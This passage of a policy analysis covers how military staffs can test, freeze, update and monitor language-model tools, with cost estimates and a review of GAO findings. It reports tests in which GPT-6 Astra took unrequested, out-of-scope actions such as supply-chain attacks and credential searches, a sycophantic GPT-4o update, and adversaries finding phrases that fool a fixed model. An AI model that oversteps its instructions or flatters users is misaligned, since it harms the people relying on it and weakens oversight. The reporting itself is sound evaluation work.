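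Graders, whether automated or human, also make mistakes. If an automated grader misses one failure in five, 3,000 runs with no reported failure support a claim of at most about 1 failure in 800 runs. If it wrongly marks 1 percent of good answers as failures, versions with failure rates of 1 and 2 percent appear to fail about 2 and 3 percent of the time, and telling them apart takes about 3,900 runs per version. Officers can recheck every answer the grader rejects, but to find the failures it missed they must also read a sample of the answers it accepted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says it has published a statistical framework for assessing such graders. Officers' labels can also be wrong. If two officers disagree on 5 percent of reports, a test against one officer's labels can't show an error rate of 1 percent.

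Finally, a single failure rate counts every mistake equally. A tool that marks one report of incoming fire as routine has a lower failure rate than a tool that marks ten routine reports as urgent, but the first tool's mistake may get people killed, while the second tool's mistakes waste a few minutes. A buyer can set a separate limit for each serious kind of mistake, but each limit needs its own test cases. A few days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a related warning to it: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

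### What evidence survives a version change

On the strict view, test results for one version of a model are no evidence about the next, because engineers can't show which answers the change did not affect. Littlewood and Strigini took nearly this position on repairs to critical software. A bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a repaired program except to run it for a long time.

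On the opposing view, earlier results form a prior, a starting belief that new results strengthen or weaken. A new model usually comes from the same company and is built with similar data and methods, so the 3,000 tests its predecessor passed give the staff some evidence about it. The staff can count each old run as a fraction of a new one. At half weight, the 3,000 old runs count as 1,500, and the new version needs only 1,500 clean runs of its own.

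If the old results are irrelevant, the staff has run a weaker test. A version that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, but about a 22 percent chance of completing 1,500. If the old results were given a weight of nine-tenths, the new version would need only 300 runs, and the same bad version would pass about three times out of four.

The choice of weight therefore decides the outcome, and it needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A staff could look at a vendor's record instead. For an observer with no earlier opinion, they give the chance that the next product will succeed after n successes in n attempts as

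(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After five updates without a serious loss, the chance that the sixth will also be sound is 6/7, or 86 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes 18 sound updates in a row, which is six years for a vendor that releases a new model every four months. Littlewood and Strigini consider even the formula behind these figures optimistic, because it assumes that each new product resembles the earlier ones.

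The public record doesn't contain a long series of this kind. OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In AISI's simulations of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a particular unrequested, out-of-scope action in 6.3 percent of runs and its newer GPT-6 Astra in 29.2 percent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). By the formula for comparing versions, about 40 independent runs of each model would usually be enough to detect a difference this large. Knowing which action to test for is harder, and AISI designed its test after real incidents had drawn attention to that action.

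OpenAI, by contrast, reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorized actions in realistic office settings. In one simulation of 54,218 tasks, the newer model received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and the older one 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. However, flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more frequent. These results don't contradict AISI's, because AISI switched off the safeguards that would normally block the action it studied. Together, the results suggest that a prior based on overall performance is a poor guide to any one kind of failure.

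There is a stronger case for using old test results as a prior when only the serving stack changes and the weights stay the same. Moving a model to other chips normally affects its output only where its top options were nearly tied, so the old failure rate is a reasonable starting estimate. But serving faults like Anthropic's in 2025 can make answers worse even when the weights are unchanged, so a staff should rerun at least a sample of the tests before relying on the old results.

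On either view, the staff can keep its list of dangerous mistakes, its test reports and the officers' judgments of them. If the old model marked a report urgent, an officer agreed, and the new model also marks it urgent, nobody has to judge that answer again. When 8 percent of labels change, as in the sorting tool's update, officers need to review 240 of 3,000 answers, which takes four hours instead of the 50 needed for a full review. This works for short labels, but two versions of a planning memo will almost never match word for word, so an officer or an automated grader has to read the new one.

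Test sets also become less useful over time. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Once every new model passes a test, evaluators can't use it to tell which model is better. A staff's own reports may become less useful for testing sooner if they leak into a vendor's training data, since a model can then do well on them without doing well on other reports.

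### A year of testing

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of the leading model from February 2024 through June 2026. A staff that always switched to the leading model would have changed models about every seven weeks, and the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models encourages a similar pace.

The table below estimates the testing load for one tool if staff test seven versions a year with 3,000 runs each. That many runs is enough to compare a new version with saved results from the old one and, if none fails, to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The checking times are assumptions. The prices for long agent tasks are the median costs of one run in AISI's network test, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

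| Kind of test | Per version | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that software compares with known answers | Mostly computing time | Mostly computing time |
| Labels that an officer checks in 1 minute | 50 hours | 350 hours |
| Planning memos that an officer checks in 20 minutes | 1,000 hours | 7,000 hours, or about four full-time officers |
| Long agent tasks at $168 each (GPT-6.2 Astra) | $504,000 | $3.5 million |
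| Long agent tasks at $429 each (GPT-6 Astra) | $1.29 million | $9.0 million |

Testing a tool with a small set of right answers is manageable once the staff has the test reports and can send them automatically. If GenAI.mil still has no API, somebody would have to paste in 21,000 reports a year. Free-text advice takes far more work to test because people have to judge it. Two independent readers per memo would double the figure, and a headquarters may use a model for ten tasks, each with its own typical mistakes.

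Long agent tasks also take time. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours, so 3,000 runs would take about 53 days even with 100 running at once, which misses the 30-day target. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 15.4 hours a run, would need about 19 days. Most staff work is shorter and cheaper than breaking into a network, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical figure. They also leave out the work of checking what each agent did.

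Evaluators are looking for ways to save tokens and time. Some tests of advanced models now use hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, and faster releases leave less time to run them. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. In a planned test of 200 questions with ten runs each, it removed 57 to 97 percent of the runs without changing the overall conclusions.

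A military buyer probably can't reduce testing as much when looking for rare failures. The program requires more data when a model's estimated success rate is below 1 percent, because a single success may be what the testers are looking for. Searching for a dangerous mistake that occurs once in 1,000 answers has the same difficulty. Stopping early saves the most testing on bad versions. If the rules allow no failures, a version that fails once in 100 runs will usually be rejected within the first few hundred, and only good versions need all 3,000 runs.

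### Who would run the tests

The Pentagon has some capacity for this work, since according to Anthropic, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each new Claude model before use. It is unclear how many prompts they used.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote the test manual for AI-enabled systems, to cut its staff to 46 people, about half its earlier size, and to end its contractor support. The armed services' own test organizations run most operational tests, but the order reduced the number of independent reviewers who check the services' test plans and can object when a program tests too little. The four full-time readers in the table, who would cover only one tool, would equal almost a tenth of the office's remaining staff.

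The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a permanent program of shared tests. According to the memo, the Pentagon has no standard, enforceable safety tests for AI, especially for open-ended uses, and relies on pilot projects such as one begun with Scale AI in February 2024. Under the proposal, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) would lead a central collection of tests and results, vendors would have to take part before winning a contract, and testing would continue after deployment.

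A shared collection of tests would save each headquarters from repeating the general ones. It couldn't replace local tests, because units receive different reports and can tolerate different mistakes. The memo partly addresses this by calling for tests that reflect particular regions and missions.

The memo suggests adding $10 million to an existing $10 million for testing and research, which looks small next to the estimates above. If the Pentagon spent all $20 million on long agent tasks at the prices in the table, it could keep testing two to five such tasks for a year. The same money would cover many more short questions with known answers, so testers may be tempted to concentrate on those even where the more serious risks lie in agents and advice.

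The memo also notes that experts haven't agreed on how often to retest a deployed model, and it calls for the Pentagon to study intervals based on risk. Testing more often catches a silent change sooner but leaves fewer runs for each test. Suppose a staff reruns 300 reports every month and already has 2,300 results from the old version. A jump in the failure rate from 5 to 20 percent would show in the first month. A rise from 1 to 2 percent would take nearly eight months to detect reliably, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the model again.

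## What freezing a model costs, and the middle course of changes approved in advance

A staff can avoid most of this retesting by keeping the version it has already tested, which engineers call pinning or freezing the model. But the staff then gives up improvements and fixes, and it needs chips, software and a license to keep the old model running. These drawbacks depend on how much of the system the staff freezes.

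### Grades of pinning

| Grade | What stays fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | The name | The weights and the whole serving stack |
| Dated snapshot | The weights, while the vendor still offers them | Chips, numerical code, filters, routers and the vendor's own prompts |
| Hashed weights on owned hardware | The weights, which the owner can check | Whatever the owner's administrators and contractors change |
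| Whole serving stack | Weights, software, settings, system prompt and chips | Answers, through random sampling, batching and caching |
| Deterministic inference on top | All of these, plus the answer to any given input | The inputs, including wording, retrieved documents and earlier conversation |

A staff that uses a hosted service can usually do no more than pin the model to a dated snapshot. That would have prevented the unnoticed switch of models in the sorting tool, but not Anthropic's server faults of 2025. A staff that runs hashed weights on its own machines can check which model is running without relying on the vendor, though one of its administrators can still edit the system prompt.

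Deterministic inference works only within one frozen stack. *BlockLock* (2026) proposes a way to make answers repeatable, but its guarantee holds only within a single deployment. An A6000 and an A100, two Nvidia chips of the same generation, count as different deployments, and so do one A6000 and two A6000s sharing the work. Changing the software can matter as much as changing the chip. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) deals with pairs of programs that each repeat their own results exactly but produce different results from each other.

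Repeatable answers can still be wrong, but they are useful, mainly for testing and investigation. If an unchanged tool labels 14 to 35 of 500 reports differently from one run to the next, the staff can't tell which changes after an update come from the new model. With a deterministic tool, every changed label comes from the update. After an incident, investigators can also reproduce the answer an officer saw.

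### The price of deterministic inference

Thinking Machines Lab published an early measurement of the slowdown from making a model's answers repeatable in September 2025. It asked a model with 8 billion weights, running on one chip, for 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The serving program vLLM took 26 seconds in its normal mode and 55 seconds with the company's first batch-invariant code. Improving one part of that code cut the time to 42 seconds. LMSYS then tested SGLang's deterministic mode on a model of the same size. The two faster versions of that mode took 24 to 46 percent longer than normal, depending on the length of the texts and the code used.

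Large models can slow down much more. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three, including one with 235 billion weights, and found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode cut the number of tokens generated per second by up to 74 percent. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper by the system's own developers, reports that its deterministic code lengthened response times by only about 1.8 percent on Nvidia's Hopper chips.

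The table converts these results into the number of chips needed to do the same work in the same time, assuming the work divides evenly among them.

| Measurement | Reported cost | Chips needed, if normal mode needs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, improved code | 62 percent longer | 1.6 |
| LMSYS, SGLang | 34 percent longer on average | 1.3 |
| *LLM-42*, SGLang | 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second | 1.3 to 1.6 |
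| Zhao and colleagues, vLLM on large models | Up to 74 percent fewer tokens per second | Up to 3.8 |
| *EigenAI*, own code | 1.8 percent longer | About 1.02 |

Average slowdowns understate the delay on a busy server, because waiting requests pile up. In the *LLM-42* tests, with 18 requests arriving per second, SGLang's deterministic mode raised the median time for a complete answer from 2.8 to 10.6 seconds. The slowest 1 percent of requests took at least 71 seconds, up from 17. A headquarters that bought only enough chips for its normal load would notice the delay most during an operation.

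The slowdown would hardly matter for a sorting tool that handles a few hundred reports a day. But on a shared server, one user's need for repeatable answers can slow everybody else. With 11 requests running together in SGLang, the server produced 931 tokens a second in normal mode, but about 415 when one of the requests required a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower code.

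*LLM-42* proposes limiting the extra computation to requests that need repeatable output. The server generates text at full speed, then recomputes the latest tokens with a fixed order of addition. If the two results differ, it discards the text from that point and continues from the last matching token. A staff could turn this on for labels and target rankings and leave it off for routine drafting. However, the prototype can't reuse stored results between turns of a conversation, and agents depend on such reuse to avoid repeating a lot of work.

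Zhao and colleagues' system processes each new prompt alone, then generates answers in batches that always have 256 places, filling any empty ones with dummy tokens. Its overall output was more than double that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode, so it suits a server with many simultaneous requests. It was slower than the batch-invariant code when only one request was running and the batch had more than 64 places, so it would be a poor choice for a headquarters that sends few requests.

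Buyers should also test the claim that answers repeat. Zhao and colleagues support this claim with a mathematical argument and an experiment, but the experiment used only 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer. Comparing only eight tokens would have missed the divergence in the answers about Richard Feynman, which began at the 103rd token. Zhao and colleagues also checked that the probabilities of the chosen tokens matched exactly, which is stronger evidence than matching words. *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, by the software engineer monishver11, describes a vLLM test in which two ways of generating text should have given identical results with batch invariance switched on. The test sometimes failed on Nvidia's L4 chips but passed on other hardware. A staff therefore needs to test long answers on its own chips before it relies on a setting called "deterministic".

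### Keeping old chips and old code

Keeping the whole stack means keeping the same model of card, but not the original cards. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), two cards of the same model should produce results that match to the last bit, because both have the same number of active cores and add numbers in an order fixed in the silicon. A spare of the same model can therefore replace a failed card. If a server has eight cards and one card in twenty fails each year, the unit should expect two failures in five years. It would be wise to buy the spares at the start, since chipmakers move on to new designs.

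When a unit runs out of spare chips, it has to buy different ones, which can change the model's answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* offers a partial solution. Its code gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips for the linear layers, the large multiplications that make up much of a model's computation. The paper reports that this slows the model far less than an earlier method that converts the weights to 32-bit numbers. If engineers can extend the code to every other operation, a unit could replace old chips without changing any answers.

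Frozen software has a similar problem, because it lacks the features that newer versions add. One edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation lists support for a wide range of Nvidia chips and for some AMD and Intel chips. Another edition, apparently older, limits the feature to Nvidia's newer H and B series. A unit that froze the older software on A100 chips would have no official deterministic mode unless it broke the freeze to update.

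A model costs money to run even if it never improves. Officials connected with Project Linchpin, an Army AI program, told government auditors that agencies often underestimate the cost of maintaining AI infrastructure, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. Army officials also cited proposed license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year for the AI in the XM-30, a planned combat vehicle. That AI may not be a language model, but buyers of language models could face the same kind of annual fee.

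### When the vendor retires the model

A snapshot on a vendor's servers lasts only as long as the vendor offers it. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a commercial model. In August 2025 it announced that it would retire Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it did so in October. Customers who had pinned the October 2024 snapshot got about a year of stability, including the 11 weeks' notice they had to move to another model.

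Eleven weeks is enough to retest a tool that produces short labels, but checking 3,000 planning memos takes about 1,000 hours. A staff would need three people reading full-time to finish before the old model was retired. Cloud providers set their own retirement dates, which can differ between their commercial and government services, so a unit has to check the date for the service it uses. A contract can require a longer period before retirement.

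A copy on the unit's own machines keeps working after the vendor stops supporting it. It may still need a license, and a political decision can end its use. The static copies of Claude on military networks could have kept running after February 2026, but the Pentagon ordered their removal.

Published weights give a buyer the most control. A unit can download them, record their hashes and keep them for as long as the license permits, but it has to supply the serving stack and the engineers to maintain it. The model may also be less capable than the best closed one.

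Another option is escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of closed weights and releases it if the vendor goes out of business or stops supporting the model. Companies already use escrow for ordinary source code. For a language model, the deposit would also have to include the serving software, settings and prompts, and somebody would have to check that the whole package runs. Vendors that guard their weights closely will probably charge a lot for this or refuse.

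### What a frozen model misses

How much capability a staff loses by freezing a model depends on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models completed about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. A model frozen in early 2024 would have been nearly useless for work that its successors could often do. Progress was also fast in 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the institute's simulated company network took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra's.

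For narrow tasks, replacing an old model may improve results only slightly. GPT-5 already answered more than 98 percent of Ku's law school admission questions correctly, so a successor could add less than two points. The sorting tool's update raised agreement with the officers from 94 to 96 percent. If the tool works well enough for its purpose, the staff can skip several versions without losing much. Updates matter more for an agent that plans supply movements over many steps, because a small gain at each step can determine whether the whole task succeeds.

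A frozen system also keeps its security flaws, including those in the serving program, which attackers can target like any other software. In April 2025, vLLM's developers fixed a critical flaw that could let somebody on the same network run their own code on servers that used one optional component. A unit that used this component and refused the update to protect its baseline would have remained vulnerable. Closed networks reduce the danger but do not remove it, since an intruder may already be inside.

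The weights have a different kind of weakness. An enemy may learn that a certain phrase in an intercepted message makes the sorting tool mark a report as routine. If the enemy can get a copy of the same model, it can try millions of phrases in private and use the best one months later. Every headquarters with that version would be vulnerable. Attackers benefit from time to study a fixed target. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against such manipulation, adapting their methods to each one. Their attacks got past most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them.

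If an enemy has found a phrase that fools the model, replacing the model forces them to start again only if the phrase fails on the new one, and attacks often carry over between related models. Keeping the version in use secret may help for a while. Controls outside the model, such as a rule that officers see every report from certain units however it is labeled, protect both old and new models.

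Finally, a frozen model's information goes out of date. Training data usually end some months before a model's release, so by the end of a two-year freeze the model's information can be almost three years old. Training data from before September 2025 wouldn't show that the Pentagon had started to call itself the Department of War. More seriously, the model might give a brigade's prewar location as its current one.

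Engineers usually make up for a frozen model's outdated knowledge by having the system search a store of current documents. The weights stay fixed, but the documents change every day, and the answers change with them. A staff that relies on this search therefore has to control the document store as well. It can save a dated copy each day and record which documents the model received, so that answers can be traced even as the documents are updated. The model may also give its old knowledge more weight than a new document, so tests should include questions on which the two conflict.

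### What a replacement costs

Installing another model on a classified network can take minutes, according to Scientific American. The related work takes much longer, because engineers have to disconnect the old model from each product that uses it and the new one must pass security review. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, called software changes in the department "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

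Prompts need rewriting because the format that suits one model often doesn't suit the next. A prompt may also contain workarounds for the old model's faults. If the old model marked too many reports urgent, a clerk may have added a line telling it to use that label sparingly. With the same line, a new model without the fault could label too few reports urgent and miss real emergencies. Staff have to find each workaround, recall its purpose and test whether the new model still needs it, but few keep good enough notes to do this.

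Operators then have to learn how the new model behaves. Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on machines), expects a "slightly heightened risk" of it in the early stages after a swap. Staff who no longer see the old model's mistakes may conclude that the new one is reliable. The most experienced users have the most to relearn because they built the most elaborate workarounds for the old model. Kahn was giving her expert opinion, not reporting a measurement.

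Retesting also takes about 50 hours of an officer's time for a version that produces short labels, and far more for one that gives advice or acts as an agent.

### The case for updating quickly

A cautious staff can easily overlook the harm done by the current model while weighing the harm a bad update would do. Suppose the current sorting tool misses 2 in 1,000 reports of incoming fire, a new one misses 1 in 1,000, and the headquarters receives 30 such reports a day. Each month spent on approval then leads to about one additional missed report. A six-month review would have to prevent five or six missed reports to be justified.

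Defense Secretary Hegseth applied this reasoning to the whole department in January 2026. In a speech reported by KJZZ, he complained of committee cycles "measured in months and years" and argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't behave quite as intended. An opponent can also buy or copy new models, and is unlikely to wait for an American review.

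Frequent updates also keep an organization in practice. A staff that replaces its model every few months has current test reports, people who know how to run the tests, and prompts with few fixes that nobody remembers. If it waits two years, it has to change everything at once, possibly on the vendor's schedule. The Pentagon's move away from Claude took about seven months, partly because officials first had to find out which systems used it. When an approved tool falls too far behind, people may use better ones on their own phones, where nobody controls the version or protects the data.

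These are strong arguments for shortening the time between a model's release and its approval. They give much less support to skipping tests, because the benefit depends on the new model being better at the task. In the example above, a staff has to run thousands of reports to distinguish a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000. The arguments also don't favor silent updates, since telling users about a change doesn't delay fielding it.

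### A yearly refresh compared with a 30-day cadence

A worked example shows how these drawbacks interact. Suppose the sorting tool labels 10,000 reports a month and gets 600 wrong in the first month, the same 6 percent as in the original test. The vendor releases a better model every month, and each makes 25 fewer errors a month than the one before, so the model released in the twelfth month makes 325. Staff need a month to learn a new model's weak points. During that month they catch 20 percent of its errors before they cause harm, and afterward 50 percent. Every schedule begins with a new model in the first month, and each version takes 50 hours to check.

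| New model installed | Errors by the tool in a year | Errors that staff fail to catch | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 7,200 | 3,780 | 50 hours |
| Every six months | 6,300 | 3,465 | 100 hours |
| Every three months | 5,850 | 3,510 | 200 hours |
| Every 30 days | 5,550 | 4,440 | 600 hours |

Replacing the model every month gives the staff the most accurate tool, but the most errors go uncaught because the staff never gets to know any version. With yearly replacement, fewer errors go uncaught, even though the tool makes 1,650 more mistakes. Replacing the model two to four times a year leaves fewer uncaught errors than either schedule.

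All of these numbers are invented, and the ranking depends on them. If experienced staff caught only 40 percent of errors, the yearly and monthly schedules would tie. If staff caught 20 percent regardless of experience, the monthly schedule would be the best of the four. It would also beat the yearly one if models improved fast enough to make fewer than 188 errors a month by the twelfth month. The case for rapid updates is strongest where models are improving quickly or users have little chance to spot mistakes. A staff can estimate its own catch rate by having an officer recheck a sample of labels and compare the errors found with those the clerks had already reported.

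The example treats every update as an improvement. If one update in 50 instead has a serious fault that testing misses, a staff that updates once a year has a 2 percent chance of installing a faulty version that year, and one that updates every month has about a 22 percent chance. But the monthly staff would probably also replace the faulty version sooner. The example also omits the security flaws that a longer freeze leaves unpatched.

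### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have faced the same choice between freezing software and reviewing every update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and the FDA completed guidance for AI devices two years later.

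A plan has to describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. A company whose software looks for signs of disease in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from additional types of scanner. The plan would specify where the images come from, how the company keeps the test images separate from the training images, and what score a new version must reach before it can be used. If the company wants the software to look for a different disease, it generally has to apply again, because the plan must keep the device within its intended use.

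This method assumes that the manufacturer controls the training. A headquarters that buys a general-purpose model does not, and it can't describe the next set of weights in advance. It can still decide what it will accept. A plan for the sorting tool might let the staff install a new version without a full review under these conditions:

- The new version comes from the same vendor as a dated snapshot, and the surrounding software still accepts only "urgent" or "routine".
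- It agrees with the officers on at least 94 percent of the test reports.
- It marks all of 3,000 reports of incoming fire urgent.
- It changes no more than 5 percent of the labels given by the version in use.

The update in the original example agreed with the officers on 96 percent of reports but changed 8 percent of the labels. Under this plan, it would go to reviewers despite its better score. They might well approve it after telling the clerk which reports to recheck.

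A plan like this could also help apply the White House memorandum of June 2026, which bars companies from materially modifying AI systems without the government's knowledge and approval. The plan's limits would define what counts as material for each tool, and the plan would count as approval for everything within them. It is unclear whether lawyers would accept this. The plan would also help meet the 30-day target, since software can check most of the conditions in a day or two.

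Preapproved changes can add up. If six successive updates each change 5 percent of the labels, the latest version could label up to 30 percent of reports differently from the version reviewers originally approved. The plan therefore needs a second limit, on the total change from that original version. The plan also covers only what its tests measure. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed OpenAI's tests because none of them measured sycophancy, and a change plan built on the same tests would have allowed it.

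### Running both versions, releasing in stages and going back

Real use can reveal some of what a test set misses. Running the new version beside the old one is one safe way to get this evidence. Both label every incoming report, but the staff sees only the old model's labels, and an officer reviews the cases where the two differ. At about 330 reports a day and an 8 percent difference, the officer would review about 26 reports a day, which would take less than half an hour. In a month the officer would see nearly 800 disagreements on current reports, including types of report that the archive doesn't contain.

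Running both versions doubles the computing for as long as the trial lasts. It also provides little evidence about very rare reports and none about mistakes that both models make. Agents are harder to compare because two agents can't both file the same supply request, so the new one has to work with simulated tools, which may not react as the real ones would. For written advice, the two texts will nearly always differ, so somebody has to decide which differences matter.

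In a staged release, a few users get the new version first. On a portal with two million users, even 1 percent is 20,000 people, enough to produce complaints about a common fault within hours. The first group should be able to tolerate mistakes, so a training command is a better choice than a headquarters in the middle of an operation. While both versions are in use, two units may get different labels for the same report for some weeks, so each answer needs a record of the version that produced it.

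A staff also needs a way to restore the previous version. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, and it had the old weights, the servers and the engineers at hand. A military unit would need the old weights, serving software, settings and prompts in a form that it has recently tested. If a vendor hosts the model, the contract must require the vendor to keep the old snapshot available for some time after each change. The staff should write into the plan in advance what triggers a return, such as two missed reports of incoming fire in a week, so that nobody has to argue about it during a crisis.

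Restoring an earlier model doesn't undo everything the update did. If the faulty version wrote summaries into a document store, the restored model will still read them. Rolling back also reopens any security hole the update closed. Keeping security fixes to the serving software separate from model changes, where possible, makes it easier to undo one without the other.

### Monitoring after fielding

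All of this requires somebody to monitor the system in use. For the sorting tool, this could mean logging the model version with every label, counting how often officers overrule the tool, and having one officer recheck 50 random reports a week. If officers overrule the tool less often, the model may have improved, or tired officers may have stopped checking its labels. The weekly recheck helps to distinguish between the two.

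The British Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936 (November 2024), applies to AI throughout its service life, not only up to acceptance. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry. A directive like this establishes who must answer for a system that gets worse, but each project still has to decide what to measure and how often.

American guidance also favors monitoring, but is less binding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) includes continuous monitoring in its framework of key practices for federal AI. According to GAO, the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy adopted monitoring as one of four principles from that framework. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires monitoring. Most other AI projects are guided by six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memo, which encourage real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed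 GAO's latest review, told NPR in a report republished by KJZZ that the memo is "not a department instruction."

That review, published on October 14, 2026, gives the best available picture of practice. The GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, whose uses include identifying targets and supporting tactical decisions. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Most projects had taken at least first steps toward following the tenets. The sample is small, and a project at an early stage may reasonably have no monitoring plan yet.

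The shortage of staff is better documented. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, and officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April. A council meant to share solutions among the services didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four Pentagon components said they had problems in that period that closer cooperation could have eased.

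ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that the department's 2026 AI strategy gives priority to speed. The GAO argues that responsible practices help the department adopt AI faster. This is plausible for model updates in particular. A unit that monitors its tools can install a new version after a shorter test, because it will notice many faults early and can return to the old version. Without monitoring, the unit has to find every fault before installation or freeze the model for longer.

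The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing, but had carried out neither by October 22.
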